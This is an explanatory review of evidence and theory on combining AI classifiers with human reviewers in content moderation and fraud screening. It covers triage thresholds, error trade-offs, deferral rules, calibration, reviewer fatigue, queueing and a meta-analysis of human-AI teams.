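# Does combining AI classifiers with human review beat either alone? The evidence from content moderation and fraud screening

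## How classifiers and reviewers share the work, and what counts as doing better

Content moderation means deciding which posts, images and accounts an online platform will carry under its own rules. Fraud screening means deciding which transactions a bank, payment company or online shop will let through. Most large companies use both software and people for this work. A classifier is a program that scores how likely an item is to break a rule or be fraudulent. It scores nearly every item, and reviewers, who may be called moderators, raters, analysts or caseworkers, judge some fraction of them. Classifiers used to be purpose-built models trained on thousands of labelled examples. Increasingly they are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, which can apply a written policy directly.

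Companies came to combine classifiers with human review for practical reasons, starting with volume. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Speed also matters because a harmful post can spread while it waits for review. A reviewer takes seconds to minutes to decide, not counting time in the queue, according to *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a study at Google by Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024). The material can also harm reviewers. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes people who clear feeds of extreme and disturbing content and are often harmed by the work. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams*, Meta gave a version of this reason, listing "repetitive reviews of graphic content" as work better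 suited to technology.

Those are reasons to automate, but the need to judge context is a reason to use people. Oversight Board (2024), a paper from the body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, lists satire, awareness-raising and condemnation as content that automated systems may misread. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a misleading public-health headline, a screenshot of it, and a third, almost identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can easily see the difference, but software that removes near-copies may take down the true version with the false one.

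Sources disagree on how much of this advantage reviewers still have. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that an LLM works from past language and so cannot replace people in judging current usage. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) claims that newer systems follow subcultures, slang and shifting code words. Meta has acted on that belief. By mid-2026, LLMs had taken over roughly half of its human review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

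### From upload to appeal

Suppose someone posts a comment on Facebook mocking a classmate. At the moment of posting, a model predicts how likely the comment is to be bullying. A separate enforcement system then uses that prediction to decide whether to delete the comment, show it to fewer people, send it to a reviewer, or do nothing. A threshold is the score above or below which the system acts without a person. In an easy case, such as a near-copy of something already removed, the system might delete the comment outright or ask a reviewer to confirm, as *Common Automation Models*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains. The comment about the classmate gets a middling score and stays up.

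The classmate reports it, but a person may not look at the report. Meta says that its technology handles some user reports by itself. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) examined Facebook's practice that year of telling some users that a high volume of reports had prevented any review of theirs. Platforms have a reason to ration human review, since reviewers rejected about 90% of user reports on the Google queue that Thomas and colleagues studied.

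If the comment reaches the review queue, its place depends on how much harm it could do, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. Whether a comment is bullying often depends on the relationship between two people, so Meta's *How review teams work* lists bullying as content for reviewers with the right language and subject expertise, who can pass it on to specialists. The reviewer removes the comment, and that decision also becomes training data for the classifier. The person who posted it can then appeal.

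A card payment goes through much the same stages, except that the customer is waiting at the checkout and any complaint comes from the cardholder weeks later.

### Four ways to divide the work

"Human in the loop" can describe at least four ways of combining classifiers with human review, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

In triage, the classifier decides the cases that are clearly acceptable or clearly violating and escalates the rest to a reviewer. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes LLMs taking items out of review queues when the system is highly confident that they are acceptable. Thomas and colleagues simulated this on English comments that Google's reviewers had already labelled. With the threshold set so that 99% of violations still reached a person, the LLM could drop 54.5% of the acceptable comments in the violent-extremism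 queue and 98.2% in the election-misinformation queue. With 95% of its removals correct, it could remove 99.7% of election misinformation without human review, but only 48.8% of harassment. The work triage saves therefore depends heavily on the rule being enforced. It also depends on choosing the right cases to escalate, a problem that has its own theory and is the subject of work such as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026).

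When the classifier only advises, the reviewer makes every decision. The classifier may suggest a verdict, highlight a phrase or point to the relevant clause of the policy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends this use for cases with ambiguous intent or unfamiliar cultural context. The danger is that reviewers may rely too much on the classifier and accept its answer when it is wrong.

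In a third arrangement, checking, the classifier is used to flag human decisions for a second look. A reviewer and the classifier both judge the same item. If they disagree and the classifier is confident enough, the item goes to additional reviewers, whose majority decides. The classifier never overrules a reviewer, but the extra reviews add to the reviewers' work.

The last arrangement is review on appeal, in which the classifier makes every initial decision and a person sees only those that users contest. At Meta, people still make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. Thomas and colleagues sensibly add that an appeal should not go back to the same LLM. Review on appeal can correct wrongful removals, but missed violations need some other route to a reviewer, because people don't appeal when their own scams are left up.

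Platforms run several of these arrangements at once. The mocking comment above went through triage, then to a reviewer who may well have seen a classifier's advice on the screen, and then through an appeal.

### Counting the errors

A classifier or reviewer produces a false positive by treating an acceptable item as a violation or fraud, and a false negative by missing a real violation or fraud. In an invented but realistic case, 1,000 of a million posts break a rule, and a classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the acceptable posts.

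| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Breaks the rule | 900 | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 999 (false positives) | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, here 900 of 1,899, or 47%. More than half of the flags are wrong, although the classifier wrongly flags only one acceptable post in a thousand. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.90% of posts, slightly more than this classifier's 99.89%.

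The general formula is short. If a share $\theta$ of items break the rule, and the classifier has recall $r$ and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable items, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\theta}{r\theta + f(1-\theta)}.$$

When violations are rare, the share of detections that are false depends mainly on the size of $f$ relative to $\theta$. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the same case for Pinterest, the image-sharing site, and find that with both at 0.1%, about half of all detections are false. Such rarity is normal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. However, Dobi and colleagues add that when experts look at the false positives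 in their system, they usually find material that comes close to breaking the rules.

This is also why precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision at work. In the Google study, the best harassment prompt had 85.7% precision on a test set in which half the comments were violations. It caught 96.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the acceptable comments. With the same two rates, precision would fall to about 40% in a queue where one report in ten is a real violation.

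If reviewers read all 1,899 flagged posts in the table, they can clear most of the 999 flagged by mistake, but they never see the 100 violations the classifier missed. Reviewing only flagged posts can therefore raise the precision of the whole system but not its recall.

Lowering the threshold sends more of the missed violations to reviewers, along with many more acceptable posts. Raising it sends fewer of both. In early 2025, Meta raised some thresholds, switched off some of its less accurate systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It reported half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meanwhile, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which the company attributed partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. Fewer false positives are therefore not enough to establish that a hybrid is better than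 the alternative. The two must also have the same recall, or someone has to decide how much each kind of error matters.

Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta reported global precision of around 91% on Facebook at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven was wrong. It has also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted in a quarter of 2025. The two figures are compatible because the first is based on the items Meta acted on and the second on all content, nearly all of which nobody would have considered removing.

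### Better than whom?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two claims that people routinely confuse. Synergy means that the hybrid outperforms both the people alone and the AI alone. Augmentation means only that it outperforms the people alone.

One of the experiments they discuss tested people on several tasks with and without an AI's predictions. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's help 69%. This is augmentation without synergy, because the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points but the AI alone was still more accurate. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, which is synergy.

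Across 106 experiments, human-AI hybrids beat people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Whether hybrids do better therefore depends on the comparison. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, so both numbers are weak evidence about triage.

Many industry claims support augmentation at most. In a live trial, Google compared reviewers who saw suspect words highlighted with the same reviewers working without highlights. This was a fair test of augmentation, but it cannot show whether the LLM alone would have done better. Meta's statement that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans, quoted in Dupré (2026), *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, compares the classifier with the reviewers and omits the hybrid. A test of synergy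 needs results for the classifier, the reviewers, and the two together on the same items.

Augmentation can still be the right target. Vaccaro and colleagues point to cases where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. On a platform of Meta's size, reviewers can't handle everything alone either, so human-only review is possible only as a comparison on a sample. Neither augmentation nor synergy accounts for cost. A triage system that matches its reviewers' accuracy while halving the amount they have to read shows no synergy, but a company might reasonably want it.

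### Who says what the right answer was?

Every figure so far depends on somebody knowing which posts really broke the rules. Researchers score against a set of answers called the reference standard, which in moderation is usually the reviewers' decisions. If those decisions are treated as the truth, the reviewers score 100% by definition, every disagreement counts as the classifier's mistake, and the classifier can at best tie.

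Thomas and colleagues used this standard and also tested it. Their LLM disagreed with Google's reviewers on 5,896 of 80,000 decisions. The researchers judged 400 of these disagreements themselves, 100 for each of four policies. On hate speech, they sided with the LLM in 49% of cases and with the reviewers in 43%; the rest lacked the context needed to decide. They sided with the reviewers more often on the other three policies, most clearly on violent extremism, by 50% to 34%. So between a third and a half of the LLM's apparent errors were probably the reviewers' errors, although the researchers had no training as reviewers and, unlike the reviewers, could not see the page on which a comment had appeared.

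Training classifiers on reviewers' past decisions, as Meta does, makes the problem worse because the classifiers also learn the reviewers' habitual mistakes. A test against the same reviewers' labels will then count those mistakes as correct.

The most common solution is to use labels from a panel with more authority than the reviewers being tested. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Golden Set" of items labelled by policy specialists. Pinterest scores both reviewers and LLMs against this set, so either could come out ahead. On adult content, the LLMs did about as well as a single non-expert reviewer and worse than the specialists. But expert labels are expensive, so the set is small, and Pinterest deliberately fills it with rare and awkward cases. Scores on it are therefore not error rates for the platform.

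Meta's *Precision* describes a lighter version, in which people relabel a sample of the items the company has acted on, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties. Even then, the labelling standard can change. Nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in the labellers' training and workflow. Meta now also uses AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models do both the enforcing and the measuring, they may miss the same violations, which would then not appear in the figures.

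What the 13% means depends on whose labels counted as correct. Meta says it tests new systems against its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If it calculated the 13% the same way, the figure is a reasonable comparison of LLMs with ordinary reviewers, but it doesn't show how either compares with the most experienced reviewers.

Appeals provide a different kind of evidence because the person appealing has a motive to find the mistake. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the company overturns, is easy to collect. But people choose whether to appeal, and some who were wronged don't. When Meta removed less content in early 2025, appeals and restorations both fell, which would have happened even if each removal was as likely to be wrong as before.

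Fraud screening has, in principle, the best standard of the three, because a stolen card eventually produces a disputed charge and a loss, regardless of what a reviewer thought of the transaction. But a payment that the system blocks cannot produce a dispute, so the company may never learn whether the customer was honest.

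## When a division of labour can beat both: the theory

On average, the hybrids that Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. But a hybrid can make fewer errors than either when the two are good at different items and each item goes to the right one. The theory is most developed for triage, and nearly all of it is based on comparing two expected costs.

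### The escalation rule

Take one reported post that a classifier has scored. If the system acts on the score, it will be wrong with some probability $e_C$, and an error costs $L$. If it escalates the post, it pays $c$ for a review, and the reviewer may also be wrong, with probability $e_R$. Escalation pays when

$$e_C L > c + e_R L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e_C - e_R > \frac{c}{L}.$$

So even when the classifier is unsure, a post is worth sending to a reviewer only if the reviewer is sufficiently less likely to get that post wrong. The gap needed grows with the cost of a review and shrinks as errors become more expensive. If a review costs $0.50 and an error costs $5, the reviewer's chance of error must be more than ten percentage points lower than the classifier's.

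A missed threat and a wrongly deleted joke rarely cost the same. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, write out the rule for unequal costs. When the classifier is about to leave a post up, the error it risks is a miss, and when it is about to remove one, the error is a wrongful removal. A reviewer can make either mistake. If $p$ is the probability that the post is a violation, the expected cost of escalating it is

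$$c + e_R\,\bigl[\,p\,L_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{wrongful}}\,\bigr],$$

and the system escalates when $e_C$ times the cost of the classifier's own possible error is larger than this.

In their test case, a classifier predicts on which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assign a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only when that chance exceeds 33%, so a single confidence cut-off can't work for both. A platform that regards a missed threat as far worse than a wrongful removal likewise needs a lower threshold for reviewing "safe" predictions than for reviewing "threat" predictions.

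Sending reviewers the posts scored near the middle, the familiar form of triage, is a special case. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, assume that both kinds of error matter equally, that reviewers never err, and that the classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning, for example, that exactly 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are violations. Reviewing a post with score $p$ then prevents $\min(p, 1-p)$ errors on average. This is highest when $p = 0.5$, so reviewers should take the posts scored closest to 0.5.

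Even with perfect reviewers, though, the borderline post isn't always the best one to send for review. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model posts whose harm varies in degree. Suppose posts of one type are all very slightly annoying, and their average harm is on the line between keeping and removing. Little is lost whichever way the system decides. Posts of another type are usually harmless but occasionally terrible, so their average harm is well within the acceptable range. A system that selects posts by how close their average harm is to the line would send reviewers the first type, even though they could prevent much more harm by picking out the terrible posts in the second.

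### Better on the escalated posts, not better on average

Add the rule up over a whole set of escalated items and the result is simple. Outside the set nothing changes. Inside it, the reviewers' accuracy replaces the classifier's. If the set $S$ makes up a share $s$ of all items, then

$$\text{change in overall accuracy} = s \times (\text{reviewers' accuracy on } S - \text{classifier's accuracy on } S).$$

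Escalation therefore raises accuracy if and only if the reviewers are more accurate than the classifier on the escalated items, regardless of how accurate either is overall. A company can estimate the break-even reviewer accuracy before hiring anyone by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those items in a labelled sample.

Yu and colleagues checked this on the river data with simulated reviewers. The classifier was right on 93.05% of the days that their rule escalated, so the predicted break-even accuracy for reviewers was also 93.05%. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, since the formula is an identity and the simulated reviewers erred at random, as the formula assumes.

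The classifier was slightly more accurate on the escalated days than on all days together. Because the rule weighted misses so heavily, it sent many "safe" predictions to review that were almost certainly right. Such a rule can make it hard for reviewers to improve on the classifier, and a platform that escalates for safety's sake may find that its reviewers overturn very little.

A less accurate second judge can still improve combined accuracy if it handles the escalated items better than the first judge does. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a test in which a small language model handed its least confident answers to a second model. Alone, the small model was right 92.7% of the time and the second model 87.5%. Combined accuracy was 93.4% when the small model handed over 10% of its answers, but 87.7% when it handed over half. The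 second judge was a model, not a person, and the paper claims no reliable gain at 10%. The loss at 50% is much larger, and the break-even result predicts such a loss when escalation extends to items that the first judge handles better.

### A worked example

Suppose users report 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 are violations, and each human review costs $0.50. All the numbers in this example are invented. The classifier sorts the posts into three bands by score. Acting alone, it removes the high band and leaves the rest up.

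| Score band | Posts | Violations | Classifier's errors | Reviewers' errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 6,000 | 5,820 | 180 (3%) | 180 (3%) |
| Middle | 14,000 | 3,500 | 3,500 (25%) | 1,680 (12%) |
| Low | 80,000 | 680 | 680 (0.85%) | 1,600 (2%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,360 | 3,460 |

The classifier alone makes 4,360 errors, and reviewers alone make 3,460 for $50,000. A hybrid that sends only the middle band to reviewers makes 180 + 1,680 + 680 = 2,540 errors for $7,000, which is synergy in the strict sense because it makes fewer errors than either alone. Compared with the classifier alone, the hybrid avoids 1,820 errors at about $3.85 each. The escalation rule gives the same figure: the $0.50 cost of a review divided by the 13-point gap between the classifier's 25% error rate in the middle band and the reviewers' 12%. If an error costs the platform less than $3.85, review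 is not worth paying for.

Reviewers make more errors than the classifier on the low band, even with an error rate of only 2%. Most of those posts are plainly acceptable, so the reviewers' occasional mistakes outnumber the violations. Reviewers could do much worse on that band without affecting the hybrid. If they erred on 5% of it, reviewers alone would make 5,860 errors in total, more than the classifier alone, and the hybrid would still make 2,540.

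Either of two changes would make the hybrid worse than the classifier alone. The first is that reviewers err on 30% of the middle band, because the posts are in a dialect they don't know or the policy is vague. The hybrid then makes 5,060 errors, more than the classifier alone, and the platform has paid $7,000 for the reviews. The second is that the reviewers stay as good as before but the classifier improves until it errs on only 10% of the middle band. It then makes 2,260 errors by itself, and a platform that still sends the whole band to reviewers pays $7,000 for 280 extra errors. A narrower band may still be worth reviewing, but the old thresholds no longer mark it. This is a reason to be wary of any finding about hybrids that predates the current classifier.

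The total also hides a trade-off between the two kinds of error. If reviewers err equally often on violations and on acceptable posts, the hybrid reduces missed violations from 4,180 to 1,100 but raises wrongful removals from 180 to 1,440. Recall rises from 58% to 89%, and precision falls from 97% to 86%. Anyone who thinks a wrongful removal is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a missed violation should prefer the classifier alone, even if reviewers were free.

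Unequal costs also change the classifier's best threshold, and the classifier alone should be judged at that threshold. In the river study, the classifier with an ordinary threshold of 0.5 cost about 2.6 units a day, where one unit is the price of a review. Adjusting the threshold for the unequal costs reduced that to 0.596 without any reviewers. The best escalation rule, with perfect simulated reviewers, reached 0.416, so most of the apparent benefit of adding experts could be had by moving the threshold alone. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, the cost was 1.56, even when the rule allowed for their mistakes.

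### What the next review buys

A company that can't afford all the reviews it wants should review items in order of expected saving, from highest to lowest, until the money runs out or the saving reaches zero. The expected saving is the expected cost of the classifier's error minus the full cost of escalation. Each review is therefore expected to save no more than the one before it. Yu and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable cost falls along a convex curve as the budget grows, steep at first and then flat.

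In the worked example, the first 14,000 reviews avoid 1,820 errors. Another 6,000 reviews in the high band would cost $3,000 and avoid no errors. The remaining 80,000 would cost $40,000 and add 920 errors.

Muric and Minton found the same pattern in simulations. They measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. When the classifier gave mostly very high or very low scores, reviewing 20% of items brought F1 to about 0.93, and further review added progressively less. Precision rose sharply with a little review and then levelled off, while recall rose more gradually. On scores from a working system that matches duplicate records, reviewing fewer than 3% of pairs was enough for an F1 above 0.985. However, they did not know which of those pairs were true duplicates, so they calculated the figure by assuming that the scores were calibrated and the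 reviewers perfect. The result shows how little review a very confident classifier would need if those assumptions held.

Ranking cases by risk is a common shortcut that can waste review capacity. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 machine-written answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by likely wrongness and ranking by likely benefit from review caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 43 of the wrong answers caught by the risk ranking could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the benefit ranking. Fixed rules, not people, decided which answers counted as correctable. In moderation, the equivalent is a post that looks very suspicious but whose meaning depends on a private joke. The reviewer can't see the joke's history either, so $e_R$ is about as high as $e_C$ and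 the review is wasted.

### Learning to defer

So far the company has trained a classifier first and chosen thresholds afterwards. *Learning to defer* means training the escalation rule together with the classifier, using records of what reviewers decided. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. It has a classifier and a "rejector", which chooses between the classifier's answer and the reviewer's. During training, the system incurs a penalty whenever the party that made the final decision was wrong. For an item $x$, the ideal rejector defers when

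$$P(\text{reviewer is right} \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(y \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the probability of the likeliest label, and so the best classifier's chance of being right. This is the escalation rule again, with the price of review set to zero.

In practice, engineers give the model an extra output, "defer", alongside the ordinary labels. Training raises the score of the correct label for each example, and also raises the score of "defer" if the reviewer got that example right. Once deployed, the system sends an item to a reviewer when "defer" scores highest. Unlike a confidence threshold, which reflects only where the classifier is weak, this rule can also take into account where reviewers are strong.

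Each training example needs the post, the reviewer's decision, and a correct answer from another source. Many platforms have only the first two. If the reviewer's decision also serves as the correct answer, the ideal rejector sends everything to review.

### When confidence misleads

Both thresholds and learned rules depend on estimates of how likely the classifier is to be wrong. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a post, the post never reaches a reviewer who could correct the error. In the worked example, if an overconfident classifier moved 1,000 of the middle band's violations into the low band, the hybrid would make 3,420 errors instead of 2,540, barely fewer than the reviewers alone.

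Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%, with overconfidence growing as questions got harder. This is a serious problem for triage, which relies on low confidence to identify the hard cases that should go to human reviewers.

Asking a model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree doesn't reliably show whether it is right. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models, with 20 answers per question. On one set of school mathematics problems, agreement tracked accuracy well for the smaller model. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The paper compared escalation rules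 by their regret, which is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the model's true reliability from the start. On the medical questions, a rule that treated agreement as accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best rule that learned from experience.

Recalibrating the confidence scores is often sufficient. In the river study, a deliberately overconfident classifier cost 1.478 a day under a plain confidence rule, and 0.566 when a separate model estimated its risk of error. With the study's main classifier, whose confidence was already sound, the plain rule cost less, at 0.416 against 0.567. Across 12 other classifiers, the separate risk model and a much simpler correction of the confidence scores each won on six, and the study could not establish a difference in their average cost. It is therefore worth checking the scores against labelled cases before building anything more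 elaborate.

Labelled cases are scarce in a live queue, because normally only escalated posts get a label. If a few lucky decisions make the classifier look accurate on some type of post, the system stops escalating that type and gets no more labels that could reveal the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by assuming the lowest classifier accuracy that past reviews make plausible, so their system keeps sending a type of item to experts until there is enough evidence to stop. Lykouris and Weng instead reserve a place in the queue for a post whose label would help train the classifier, and put that post first. Under either scheme, some reviews provide information for later decisions rather than improve a decision today, and a company that counts only overturned decisions will undervalue them.

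### Passing a case on, or pooling what both know

Triage assigns each case to either the AI or a person and ignores the other, so even perfect triage can't solve cases that neither can solve alone. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration with 25 cases, in which the AI gets 13 wrong, the person gets 15 wrong, and five of those errors are on the same cases. Always choosing the right party would still leave those five errors. Solving any of them requires the two to combine what they know.

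Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an extreme case that is easy to adapt to moderation. Suppose the right response to a post depends on whether the account belongs to a spam network and whether a slang phrase is a threat. The platform can suspend the account, remove the post, do both or do neither. Only the classifier can identify the network, and only the reviewer understands the phrase. Each has to guess the other fact, so each is right half the time, and so is any system that assigns each post to one of them. If either had both facts, all its decisions would be correct.

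Their alternative is to ask the person for information and have a second model combine it with what the software already has. The information could be a verdict, a translation or a note about context. With a limited budget, the system should ask in the cases where the second model is expected to improve most on the first. This is equivalent to the ranking by expected saving.

Pooling can also make use of a reviewer whose verdicts are poor, if the errors are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather forecaster who follows every change in temperature but always guesses too high. The forecasts may not be worth buying as they are, but they are once the bias is subtracted. On four streams of test data, a system that learned such corrections had lower total costs, including fees, than seven systems that used experts' answers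 unchanged. The method relies on learning the true outcome after every prediction. The actual temperature is known the next day, but for most posts a platform never learns the right answer.

Letting the human and the AI work together can introduce new errors. Hemmer and colleagues extend their example with a hypothetical team that corrects six of the AI's 13 errors but gets two cases wrong that the AI alone would have got right, leaving nine errors. A perfect dispatcher would have left five. Reviewers who copy the classifier's verdict also bring $e_R$ closer to $e_C$, which shrinks the margin that justified the review. How often they do so has to be measured.

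### Tired reviewers and full queues

The calculations above treat each review as independent, but every escalated post tires a reviewer or delays the posts behind it. Several models from 2026 try to account for these effects, though nearly all of their reviewers are simulated.

The fatigue is real. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates an expert who tires in a similar way. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as the person warms up, then falls towards 70%. Only cases sent to the person add to the workload, so the system can gain by saving a fresh reviewer for hard cases. On image-classification tasks, it beat deferral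 methods that assumed constant accuracy. The simulation allows no breaks within a session, so it leaves out the most obvious alternative remedy for fatigue.

One of the tasks Mou and colleagues tested was sorting 24,783 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language and neither. They ran the tweets in blocks of ten past simulated reviewers whose accuracy either declined, rose and then fell, or improved with practice. A system that tracked these changes classified 92% to 94% of tweets correctly, 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points more than ordinary learning to defer. The design favoured a gain because the researchers chose each accuracy curve to cross the classifier's accuracy at least once, and because the simulated reviewers erred at random, whereas real ones err more on difficult posts. In a separate test on labelling pictures, the researchers replayed 200 recorded answers from each of three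 real people and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last too small to distinguish from chance. They say they have not validated the method with real moderators.

In the model of Saketos and colleagues, escalating an item takes up the expert's time and makes everything behind it in the queue wait longer. The system therefore escalates less as the backlog grows. It sends the expert even answers that are probably right when the queue is empty, but only the most doubtful when it is long. Fixed thresholds can't adjust like this. Lykouris and Weng point out that on a quiet day, fixed thresholds leave reviewers idle while avoidable errors go through just outside the review band, and on a busy day, posts pile up and people keep seeing them.

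Lykouris and Weng also come closest to a theorem that a hybrid beats both AI alone and reviewers alone. In their model, the worst-case loss from using only one of the two grows at least in proportion to how long a post stays in circulation, while the loss from their queue-aware rule grows only with the square root of that time. But they assume, as Saketos and colleagues do, that reviewers never make mistakes, so human-only review fails in the model only because there are too few reviewers. The result is a good argument for allocating scarce reviewers carefully, but it is not evidence that their decisions are correct.

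Queues also matter when a classifier drafts decisions and a reviewer checks them. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that this assistance can shorten the average task but lengthen the wait. If one reviewer takes exactly 60 seconds per post, and posts arrive at random, one every 75 seconds on average, the mean wait is two minutes. If the reviewer instead checks drafts in 20 seconds, but 5% of posts come back on appeal and take another ten minutes each, average working time falls to 50 seconds per post. The mean wait still rises to about six and a half minutes, because other posts queue behind the occasional long appeal. Near overload, assistance can shorten the wait. If posts arrived fast enough to keep the unassisted reviewer busy 98% of the time, the same assistance would cut the mean wait from about 25 minutes to 15.

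In the same model, the sensible response to a long queue is to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, because every minute spent checking one draft delays all the other posts. Reviewers who approve decisions with little checking on a busy day may therefore be responding correctly to the queue, and telling them to be more careful will not shorten it.

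## Laboratory experiments with people and classifiers

Most of the theory relies on simulated reviewers, who never fall for a bad suggestion or misjudge their own ability. Laboratory experiments use real people instead. The researchers already know the right answers, so they can compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same items. The drawback is that most participants are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They typically have an hour or two of practice, and their mistakes harm nobody.

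### The average of 106 experiments

The broadest evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three databases, found 5,126 papers, and kept the 74 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the combination. Those papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describe 106 experiments, many with several versions or several measures of success, which gave 370 effect sizes.

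The papers measure different things, such as accuracy, forecasting error or the quality of a piece of writing, so a meta-analysis needs a common unit. Theirs is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{hybrid}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average, and $J$ is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of –0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same loss in accuracy gives a larger g when participants' accuracy varies less, so a platform can't work out from g alone how many more posts it would get wrong.

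The average gain over people alone, 0.64, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.74. It may be somewhat too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers publish such gains more readily than failures. They found no such signs in the stricter comparison, with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone:

| Experiments included | Hybrid against the better party alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
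|---|---:|---:|
| All | –0.23 | –0.39 to –0.07 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | –0.54 | –0.71 to –0.37 |
| Decisions | –0.27 | –0.44 to –0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | –0.09 to 0.48 |
| Choices between two options | –0.53 | –0.76 to –0.31 |
| Choices among several categories | 0.11 | –0.17 to 0.39 |

Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, called the overall loss "our most surprising finding" in an article from MIT Sloan. The results in the table are even more discouraging for moderation, because deciding whether a post breaks a rule is usually a choice between two options. But the comparison between rows was not randomized, and the two-option experiments may differ from the others in many ways, including how good the AI was.

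The average is also a poor guide to how any one system will perform. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the hybrid beat both the person and the AI working alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%). The average rose from –0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, although the last figure is indistinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, both heavily studied, made no significant difference. Expertise made no significant difference either, with an average of –0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

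### Why a better AI is harder to help

In the experiment described earlier, advice from an AI produced synergy on bird pictures but not on fake hotel reviews. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and the interface and pool of participants were the same, but people working alone were better at the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to ignore advice about it. They cannot test this hypothesis with their data.

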